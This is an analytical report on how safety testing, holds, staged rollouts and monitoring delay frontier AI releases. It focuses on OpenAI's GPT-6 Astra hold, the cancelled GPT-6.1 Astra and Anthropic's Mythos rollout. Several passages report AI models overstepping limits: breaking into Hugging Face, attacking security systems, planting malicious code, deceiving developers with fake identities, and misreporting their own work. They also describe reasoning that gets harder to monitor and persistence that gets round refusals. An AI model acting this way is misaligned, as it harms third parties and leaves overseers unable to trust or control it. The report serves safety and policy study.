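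The objection is convincing against a fixed pass mark, but not against requiring a lab to audit a model and publish the results before release. That requirement would add little delay if the lab fitted its interpretability tools during training. It would also produce a record of results across models, which would be necessary for setting any future pass mark. Amodei has proposed that embedded evaluators help assess training processes as well as finished models, and they could check that the lab did the audit properly. Exercises in which auditors search for goals deliberately planted in a model could show how often they miss a real problem.

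Requiring a good result before release could cause much longer delays, because a lab may not know how to fix what an audit finds. The most direct fix, training the model until the worrying feature stops activating, might teach it to represent the same idea in a form that auditors can't read. Anthropic didn't use feature activity directly as a training signal for Mythos Preview. A lab that avoids this method has to find the cause in the training data or environment, train a new checkpoint and audit it again, which could take weeks.

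## Releases held or cancelled after a bad test result

Some tests have delayed releases, though interpretability audits haven't visibly done so. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability and released it about four weeks later. In September, the company cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results on alignment tests. These two cases are among the best public evidence of how much delay a bad result can cause, but the length of the delay still has to be estimated.

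### How a safety framework turns a result into a hold

A safety framework is a lab's written policy on which safeguards each level of dangerous ability requires. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which covers risks including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its top level is Critical, and the level below is High. Until Astra, OpenAI had rated no model above High for hacking.

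OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

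Neither condition has a numerical cutoff. Someone has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be, so a test can leave a lab unsure whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, so it started applying stricter controls.

A lab in this position can release the model when it has built the safeguards for the higher level, or when further tests show that the model doesn't need them. Count the days from the uncertain result. Let S be the time until the safeguards are ready, E the time until tests rule out the dangerous ability, and R the time until everything else is ready. Then

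added delay = max(0, min(S, E) − R)

As a hypothetical example, if the product needs another 10 days, the safeguards take 25 and ruling out the ability takes 40, the hold adds 15 days, because the safeguards are ready 15 days after the product. If the safeguards already exist, as they did for Astra's biological risks, the hold adds no time. But OpenAI had no earlier Critical model for which it might have built the cyber safeguards.

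At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so a bad test result can also stop work that the lab still needs to do on the model. The formula leaves out this effect, which also makes R longer.

### GPT-6 Astra, from the first warning to release

The slowdown started before OpenAI had any worrying result from Astra. After the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July, it halted some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, though Astra played no part in the break-in.

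| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Halted some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| August 6–7 | Concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed that its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run meant for later versions of Astra |
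| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| September 3 | Released Astra to a limited set of organizations, with wider access due within days |

The two-week training halt can't be counted as an effect of Astra's test results, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed it after the Hugging Face incident and described its purpose as hardening the systems used for training. News reports tended to connect the halt to Astra. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, presented it as a response to the discovery about the model, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* also linked it to the preliminary evidence. The confusion is understandable, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published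 two weeks before *Path to Astra*, gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

The halt applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The model can run code and use tools during this training, so a poorly isolated system is dangerous. OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, but then had to decide separately whether each workload could resume.

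After August 7, every Astra workload needed the strictest level of security. Many stayed paused while engineers moved them to better-isolated systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which probably shortened the hold, because the company needed those results before it could release the model.

### What OpenAI did during the hold

OpenAI spent part of the time determining how dangerous Astra was. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Before this, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had crossed the line. These results, together with the experts' browser and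 operating-system tests, led it to find that Astra had. E in the formula therefore never occurred, and the safeguards determined when the hold could end.

One of the two dangers OpenAI had to protect against was a criminal using Astra to attack someone. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, and in tests with jailbreaks it refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also treated accounts that looked risky more strictly and began monitoring high-risk users across multiple conversations. Much of this built on filters from earlier launches, which OpenAI had been strengthening since February.

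The other danger was that Astra could attack someone on its own, even before any release. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. A similar system monitors the public version and can stop a task.

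OpenAI also tested the new model for the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests in the simulated benchmark, and Astra never did.

Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI clarified in its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Twenty-five days after release, on September 28, the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. Astra often appeared to detect that it was in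 a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

The hold ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its own tests, and the institute's findings suggest that those tests missed something. Testers might have found it during a longer hold, but only if they had run different tests.

### How long was Astra delayed?

OpenAI has never published its original planned release date for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the timing as unclear when the company made its August 7 announcement. On September 1, a spokesperson said that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The spokesperson explained that everything had stopped after the Hugging Face incident and that OpenAI had then taken extra time over safety.

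The delay can be given an upper limit even without a planned release date. Astra came out 27 days after the August 7 statement. OpenAI was still evaluating the model in the days before that statement, so it almost certainly wouldn't have released Astra before then. The finding about hacking ability could therefore have added at most about 27 days, minus any time Astra still needed for other work. If that work needed another 10 days, for example, the finding added 17.

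The earlier training halt could have added up to 14 days, for a total of about 41, but only if it fell entirely before August 7 and Astra couldn't progress without the halted training. The spokesperson's "weeks" implies at least two. A total delay of two to six weeks is therefore consistent with the public record. The middle of that range is more likely than the top, because a model is rarely ready for release on the day its tests produce an alarming result.

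The hold on OpenAI's largest training run probably did not affect Astra's September release. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, only six days before that release, and said the work was for future versions, so any delay would affect a later model.

Outsiders were poor at predicting how long the hold would last. On August 19, for example, Miranda guessed that it might last some months, but Astra was released 15 days later.

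Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's response was new in that it also slowed work on a model still in development.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

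OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it had dropped the plan, after a report in The Wall Street Journal the same day. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks without human help. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement over the model's predecessor.

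Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it described its work to users. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that, according to the Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and in some cases didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

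Exceeding instructions is worse when an AI agent also gives a false account of what it did, because the user may not know there is anything to undo. If the agent reports honestly, the user can at least undo some of the damage.

Jain's explanation was about the model's behavior and didn't mention crossing a capability threshold. This difference affects how a lab can respond. When Astra turned out to be better at hacking than expected, OpenAI could add safeguards around it. Filters and monitors can also limit what an unreliable agent does, but OpenAI wants its models to behave well enough that the monitors never have to act. Meeting that standard usually requires going back to training, which is the slowest kind of fix.

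It is also hard to decide what to train for. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less inclined to give up on a task. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), Jain describes a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope when a model "hits friction". A model that keeps trying after a refusal may finish more work, but it may also find a way around the refusal.

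Fixing a fault found in testing can take longer than raising the test score. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. He wanted evidence that an improvement holds beyond those tests. Collecting that evidence requires building new tests after the fault is found.

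### The gap before GPT-6.2 Astra

The next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's release and 50 days after the cancellation.

The delay for users is easier to estimate here than for GPT-6 Astra because the planned release month is public. Users waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better top model, depending on whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out on October 31 or October 1. The delay affected only the top model, since OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in the meantime (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*).

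Whether those 17 to 47 days are a delay depends on what GPT-6.2 Astra is. OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the cancelled one while it worked on the faults. If GPT-6.2 Astra is essentially the repaired model, the cancellation postponed its release by that long. If OpenAI had always planned GPT-6.2 Astra for November, the cancellation did not delay a release, and users only missed a version in between. It is also possible that staff moved onto GPT-6.2 Astra after the cancellation, which made it arrive earlier or later than planned.

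Repair took up only part of the 50 days. OpenAI also presented GPT-6.2 Astra as cheaper to run and better at professional work, and those improvements needed time too. Early testers still complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. Stopping early resembles the laziness in Jain's trade-off, though the complaints don't show that safety training caused it. OpenAI believed some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, which suggests it was still changing the model close to launch.

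### Anthropic's Model 2

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model that it was using but did not intend to sell. The company called it "Model 2" in a risk report and described a "noticeable improvement" over Mythos 5 on many internal tasks. The gain was smaller than the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff used both Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

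Anthropic gave no safety reason for not releasing Model 2, though some observers saw this as another hold. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it doesn't mean to release, and that Model 2 was one of these (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). That is plausible, because a lab can learn from models that would be too expensive to serve or that a better one will soon replace. A model with no planned release can't be delayed, so Model 2 adds nothing to an estimate of delay.

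A count of public releases can miss models that are used only inside a lab. Anthropic was benefiting from a stronger model, and taking the risks of using it, without going through the checks that precede a launch. The company also said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. An AI analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if other companies slowed down while Anthropic didn't pause internally, Anthropic would most likely reach human-level AI first. Withholding a model from the public does not prevent that, and may help the lab by keeping the model away from competitors.

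### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

The new version's reason is that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, this "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted by Axios. The careful developer would fall behind, and the less careful ones would shape the most powerful models.

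The argument is somewhat persuasive, particularly for a long pause in training. It is less so for a short hold on a release, when a lab loses weeks of sales but can continue its research. Any developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A promise to pause is most valuable when a lab has a lot to lose by pausing, and the revised policy gives Anthropic a reason not to pause then.

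Outside critics have complained more broadly that such promises depend on the companies that make them. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, welcomed OpenAI's slowdown in August but pointed out that AI companies had warned of the need for safeguards more than a year earlier without adopting them. He told Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, that the companies had shown nobody could assume they would do the right thing on their own. Anthropic's withdrawal of its own commitment supports his point.

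However, Anthropic's record since February is better than the change of policy alone would suggest. It kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, and in November it paused launches because its classifiers weren't good enough. A company can evidently hold back a model without having promised to, but outsiders have lost a way to predict when it will do so or to show that it should have held back a model it released.

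### When a government takes a model offline

A White House order in June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after Anthropic had released them. We can learn little from this interruption about how long safety practices take at a lab, because the models were already out and the government made the decision. For customers, though, losing a model may be worse than waiting for one, because their work may already depend on it.

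OpenAI's hold in August, by contrast, was the company's own decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay.

### Could something other than safety explain the holds?

A lab has reasons to present an ordinary delay as a safety decision. Saying that a model is too powerful to release is better publicity than saying that it isn't finished. The lab may also be delaying because it lacks the computing power to serve a large model to everyone.

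OpenAI probably did not cancel GPT-6.1 Astra for publicity. It announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, where a new top model would have been useful, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson adds that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The stated fault was that the model misreports its own work to customers, which a company trying to advertise its product's power would be unlikely to choose.

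It's harder to dismiss the possibility that GPT-6.1 Astra was a disappointing product. Reviewers had criticized GPT-6 Astra, and a lab might find it less embarrassing to cite safety than to admit that the successor was weak. Jain said the model had improved in some respects, but OpenAI is the only source for that. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, who supported the decision, pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

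A shortage of computing power is the hardest explanation to test. OpenAI released cheaper GPT-6.1 models while it withheld the top one, which a company might do either because it was short of chips or because only the top model had failed its safety tests. A shortage fits the case of GPT-6 Astra less well, because OpenAI began a wide release four weeks after announcing the problem, which is little time to install much new capacity.

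Safety work and limited computing power can also jointly delay a release. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. At that rate, a lab with just enough chips to run a model would need about 20% more to monitor it as well. If the lab had to wait for those chips, it could truthfully attribute the delay to either the safeguards or a lack of computing power.

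OpenAI's reply to such doubts is that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its account is most credible for GPT-6 Astra, because the company had defined the Critical level before it had a model that might reach it, announced the finding within a day and then described specific work that would take weeks. The evidence for GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker. OpenAI hadn't published a pass mark for staying within scope or reporting honestly, so outsiders can't check whether the model fell short.

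Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the model but shouldn't have been the one to decide. A lab with a strong incentive to release will sometimes get the decision wrong, and a less cautious competitor may not hold its model back. Several academics who responded to the cancellation also wanted independent oversight or regulation. An outside body with access to the test results could at least establish why a release was late. At present, outsiders have to rely on what the lab chooses to disclose.

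### Holds compared with routine tests

The holds are longer than most outside testing windows, and the difference in actual delay is greater still.

| Test or hold | Length | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's test of Opus 4.6 | 3 working days | Testing time |
| CAISI's test of Opus 4.6 | one week | Testing time |
| METR's test of GPT-5 | three weeks | Testing time |
| GPT-6 Astra, after the August 7 finding | at most 27 days | Delay |
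| GPT-6 Astra, with the earlier training halt | about two to six weeks | Delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 17 to 47 days | Wait for the next top model |
| Safeguards for Fable 5 | at most about nine weeks | Delay |

Much of a testing window can overlap with product work, but a hold starts after much of that work is done. A hold includes the repair and retesting as well as the test that found the fault. OpenAI took a few days to run the evaluations that first raised concerns about GPT-6 Astra. Running them twice as fast would have saved perhaps two days, while having the safeguards ready could have saved most of the 27 days.

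Holds are also rare, so they look small in an average. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI released or planned at least eight models (three Astra, three Sol, one Luna and one Terra), and only two had a known hold or cancellation. Even with the highest estimates, 41 days for GPT-6 Astra and 47 for GPT-6.1 Astra, the average across the eight models is 11 days.

Both cases, though, involved the most capable model in the range. Averaged over the three Astra models alone, the 88 days come to about 29 days per model. Three models are too few to predict the delay for a fourth, but a lab planning a frontier release would be unwise to allow time for the tests and none for a hold after a bad result.

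## Staged rollout and monitoring after release

A lab that isn't ready to release a model to everyone can use a staged rollout, in which it admits a small group first, watches what happens, and then admits more users in steps. In 2026, the limited stage lasted 63 days for Anthropic's Mythos-class models, at most 13 days for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and at most 4 days for GPT-6 Astra. A limited stage lets the first outside users in earlier, sometimes by weeks, and may or may not delay the general release, so these figures aren't delays in themselves.

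### How the stages work

The lab first decides who gets access. For models that are good at hacking, the first users have mostly been organizations that defend important software, because they gain the most from an early start and a lab can vet them. Google planned to widen access to Carbon through its Fairwind program, which has more than 650 partners, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Applicants go through a background check. Only their internal security, incident-response and penetration-testing teams may use the model. Their use is logged, and they must log in with a phishing-resistant method.

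During the limited stage, the lab watches for misuse, harmful mistakes, outages, and safeguards that block legitimate work. Vetted defenders use the model for real work, so they soon notice if it is unreliable or if a filter blocks ordinary tasks. But they have little reason to misuse it, so a month without misuse among them is almost no evidence of what criminals would do. To learn that, the lab still needs people who attack the safeguards on purpose.

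The next group gets in when a condition is met: the safeguards reach some standard, there are enough servers, or a planned date arrives. If the lab requires the limited stage to last a certain time, then

general release = max(day everything else is ready, start of limited stage + its required length)

In a hypothetical case, the public product is ready on day 12, and the lab requires 14 days of limited use by partners before general release. If the partners start on day 12, general release falls on day 26, and the limited stage adds 14 days. If they start on day 3 because they don't need the finished app, general release falls on day 17, and the stage adds 5 days. If the public has to wait until day 40 for safeguards anyway, the stage adds no delay, and partners who start on day 3 get the model 37 days before everyone else.

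OpenAI tried an early form of staged rollout in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It staged the release by model size instead of by user. Anyone could download the smallest version in February, larger ones followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November, almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI used the intervals to study misuse and said at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of any. The full model had existed since February, so nearly all of the wait for it was due to the staged release.

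### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models is the longest recent case, and most of its dates are public.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's own staff | – |
| April 7 | About 50 partner organizations | 42 |
| June 2 | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | 56 |
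| June 9 | The public, as Claude Fable 5 | 7 |

The limited release went through Project Glasswing, a program meant to let defenders start repairing software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

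By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That figure counts flaws whether or not they had been patched, and the same announcement describes verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. The nine weeks therefore gave less protection than a reader might infer from the figure.

The second group of partners, which included power, water and healthcare organizations, had at most a week with the model before Fable 5 came out. That would have been a poor head start if the public had received the same hacking ability, which Fable 5's misuse classifiers were meant to prevent. Defenders keep their advantage over Fable users as long as the classifiers work, but not over attackers who use other companies' models. Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other developers would have Mythos-class models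 within 6 to 12 months, and by October GLM-5.3 had come close to that class in hacking ability.

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the general release on June 9. Anthropic had said in April that this release depended on safeguards that reliably prevent misuse, but it is hard to tell when the company met that condition. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed. Seven days later, Anthropic said in its launch announcement that they were ready, after a few months of improvement.

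Anthropic is unlikely to have done the decisive work in one week. In its June 2 announcement, it described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it launched were strong but imprecise; for example, they sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. Anthropic seems to have met the April condition but not the stricter one implied in June. Neither condition has a published pass mark, so outsiders can't check whether it was met.

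### What "four months" measures

Amodei's four months run from February to June, but Constantin gives no exact days. Fable 5 was released 15 weeks, or about three and a half months, after internal use began. A full four months would require Anthropic to have had the first model by February 9, which is possible, since a model exists before staff start using it widely. Amodei may also have counted calendar months from February to June without considering the exact days.

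Whichever start date he used, the figure measures the time from having a model to selling a similar one to everyone. The first 50 partners got access only six weeks after internal use began.

Glasswing probably didn't delay the general release. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept all outsiders waiting for the safeguards, the program let outside use begin 63 days earlier without changing the public date, apart from any delay caused by taking staff time from work on the safeguards. If Anthropic would otherwise have opened Mythos Preview to everyone on April 7, the public waited longer because of the safety condition, not the partner program.

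Limited server capacity may account for part of those 63 days. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5, so it was probably much more expensive to run. Anthropic had to ration access at launch even with the cheaper model, so a general release in April might have reached few people.

The limited stage has never ended for the abilities that the classifiers block. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model, the less restricted version released in November, as available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. They can now apply through standing verification programs instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them. A customer who wants Mythos's full hacking ability but can't pass the vetting is refused indefinitely, and a count of days would not capture that.

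### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after its August hold, first to customers of its Daybreak program for cyber defenders. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that many subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, who were used to getting new models on launch day, complained. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said he couldn't promise access by the weekend. Business and Pro users started to receive the model a day after launch, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, and all paying customers had it by September 7.

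OpenAI released the strongest cyber functions more slowly. The version for ordinary customers reviewed code and helped apply patches but refused to write a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw. OpenAI planned to offer a less restricted version to more defenders through Daybreak over the following weeks, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). Many defenders would therefore get the advanced functions only after the public had the restricted model. Anthropic had done the opposite with Mythos, giving partners the stronger tool nine weeks before the public got a restricted one.

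OpenAI's access program, Daybreak, predated Astra, so customers didn't have to wait for OpenAI to build one. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* describes how the program worked with GPT-5.5. Verified defenders got a version for tasks such as analyzing malware. A more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorized attacks on an organization's own systems and required stronger identity checks. A lab can do this vetting before the next model exists and reuse it at each launch.

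Google's limited stage was of intermediate length. On October 28, Google announced the model as its strongest, with leading ability in cybersecurity (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It gave a selected group of cyber defenders access that week and told everyone else they would have it "as soon as possible", without giving a date. Thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed an AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

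### Safety, servers or marketing

All of these stages look alike from outside the lab, because some people have the model and others don't. An estimate of how much safety practices delay deployment should include only the stages that wait for a safety condition. A shortage of servers or a marketing plan that gives the best customers early access would delay other users even at a lab that did no testing.

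A condition that the lab states in advance is the best evidence. Anthropic said in April what the general release of Mythos-level ability was waiting for. In June, it was equally clear that a different part of the rollout depended on servers. Fable 5 was fully available to developers who paid by use from the first day, but subscribers were to have it at no extra cost only until June 22. After that they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to their plans. (The government's shutdown of the model in June interrupted this schedule.)

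When a lab doesn't state its condition for widening access, the order in which it admits users is a useful clue to the reason for the delay. A lab worried about misuse would first admit the people it can vet best, while a lab short of servers would tend to start with those who pay the most. Astra's ordinary version went to the $100 and $200 plans before the $20 plan, and a higher fee doesn't make a subscriber safer. OpenAI had also declared its safeguards sufficient two days before the launch. The wait of up to four days was therefore probably due to a shortage of servers or poor planning, which also fits Altman's apology better than a deliberate precaution does.

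Changes to the product between stages also help show whether safety work delayed the public release. Fable 5 had classifiers that Mythos Preview lacked, as one would expect if the public release had waited for them. A model released to the public unchanged, with the same safeguards, was more likely held for server capacity or a planned date, unless the lab was using the time to collect evidence.

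Carbon is the hardest case to classify. Google had released its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, to everyone on October 13 without an initial stage for defenders, so Carbon's greater hacking ability is a plausible reason for adding one. That doesn't explain why the stage ended after 13 days. The daily usage limits and the restriction to the most expensive consumer plan suggest servers were scarce. But Google also set introductory developer prices that would double on December 1, and a company short of servers has little reason to attract demand with a discount.

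| Step | Length | Who came next | Probable reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | 63 days | The public, with new classifiers | Safety condition, perhaps servers too |
| Fable 5 as a standard part of subscriptions | No fixed date | Subscribers | Servers |
| Astra's ordinary version | 1 to 4 days | Subscribers, expensive plans first | Servers or planning |
| Astra's advanced cyber functions | "Weeks" planned | Vetted defenders | Safety condition |
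| Carbon | At most 13 days | Developers, businesses and top-plan subscribers | Unclear |

Internal records could settle the doubtful cases. A dated launch plan would show whether moving to the next stage required a test result, and server forecasts would show whether the lab could have admitted more people sooner. An embedded evaluator could check both without publishing either. Evidence that the lab had lengthened a stage after a bad result would be especially informative, since a stage that no result could lengthen isn't really a safety check.

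### Monitoring, bounties and incident response

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can keep looking for problems after launch. Automated monitors flag suspicious use, staff or other models investigate, and the lab responds by suspending an account, tightening a filter or withdrawing the model. This work doesn't delay release, though the lab must have built the monitoring by then.

Some attacks are visible only across many requests, so a lab has to keep records to detect them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including that of business customers. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log staff access to it. It has since let some vetted customers who already had zero-storage agreements keep them for Mythos 5.2 until a system that monitors data on the customer's own servers is ready. Until then, Anthropic monitors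 some users of its least restricted model less than it monitors the public, so it has to rely more on having vetted them well.

When OpenAI's monitoring of Astra detects an action the user hasn't authorized in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the task may pause so that the user can decide whether to continue; in the API, the task stops. ITmedia NEWS also reports OpenAI's disclosure that Astra's written reasoning tends to be shorter and less informative than its predecessor's, which makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra still has trouble hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, so monitoring remains useful where the model could do the most damage. But a lab that replaces earlier tests with monitoring is relying on a tool that became less effective from one model to the next.

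Bug bounties can also continue after launch, when outsiders can attack the exact version that the public uses. If a bounty hunter reports a weakness before criminals find it, the lab has a chance to fix it first. When the lab learns of a weakness before launch, it can finish the repair before criminals have access to the model.

New uses of a model can also create risks that testing at launch didn't cover. OpenAI (2026) released Astra and 26 days later, on September 29, added an appendix to its system card about "dots", which are agents that use Astra and run all the time. People have fewer natural moments to check such an agent than a chatbot. A lab can release the basic model sooner if it treats the launch of a product like this as a separate stage with its own tests.

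### When monitoring can replace earlier testing

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 shows a lab relying on monitoring for part of its safety case. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief testing window. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway. It said that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale. Another round of finding and fixing jailbreaks might have taken days or weeks. Anthropic instead accepted some risk of having to stop an attack in progress.

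Whether this is a reasonable exchange depends on the harm. Let *p* be the chance that an extra test would have found a fault, *D* the days until the lab detects the fault after release, *R* the days until it responds, *h* the temporary harm per day, and *K* the harm that remains after the response. Then

expected harm of skipping the test = *p* × (*h* × (*D* + *R*) + *K*)

Faster monitoring does little to reduce harm when the first incident causes most of it. Suppose a release has a 5% chance of a fault that does one unit of harm a day and takes three days to detect and stop. If the lab can undo all the lasting effects, the expected harm is 0.15 units. If the first incident also does 100 units of permanent harm, the expected harm is 5.15 units, and cutting the three days to one only lowers it to 5.05.

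A lab can fix an overcautious filter after launch, because users complain within hours and the lab can loosen the filter without lasting damage. Fixing a model after it has helped someone with a biological weapon is too late, because suspending the account doesn't take back the answer, and the lab may never learn what the user did with it. Cyberattacks fall in between. Cutting off an attacker can stop an intrusion that depends on the model, but it can't undo the theft of data. A lab in a hurry should therefore finish the tests for permanent harms before release, even if those harms are less likely, and postpone the others.

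Monitoring can't replace testing before an open-weight model is released, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies or recall them. Offering hosted access first, as Moonshot did for 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, protects the public only if the developer is prepared to withhold the weights after a bad result. Hosted access also can't show how the model behaves once someone retrains it to remove its refusals, so the developer has to test that itself before releasing the weights. GPT-2's staged release had similar but milder limits, since OpenAI could learn from the smaller versions but couldn't recall them.

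Internal use should be much easier to monitor because the lab knows who its users are, can record everything the model does, and can switch it off at once. But OpenAI didn't notice when its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Free Press Journal, the company learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI later extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, which might have caught the attack. However, internal use often starts before most of a model's tests are finished, and a lab can't rely on monitoring it hasn't built yet. Even good monitoring can come too late if an outsider steals the weights, because the lab then has the same problem as a developer that published them.

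## Waiting periods before internal use and delays to training

Monitoring the public's use of a model doesn't cover the period when only the lab's staff and systems are using it. That period lasted six weeks for Mythos Preview, and a model may already be helping to build its successor during it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying three steps that come before release: the training of its next model, the full internal deployment of another, and the use of new models in research on later ones. The six-week delay to training is the most likely to postpone a particular release. The wait before research use lasts only 14 days, but it applies to every new frontier model. One forecasting group expects this wait to slow AI progress more than the training delay if Anthropic maintains it.

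### Risks that begin inside the lab

Besides theft and accidents, METR warns that a lab's own employees could secretly misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons. Tests that finish after internal use has started can't prevent such misuse. METR therefore wants labs, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

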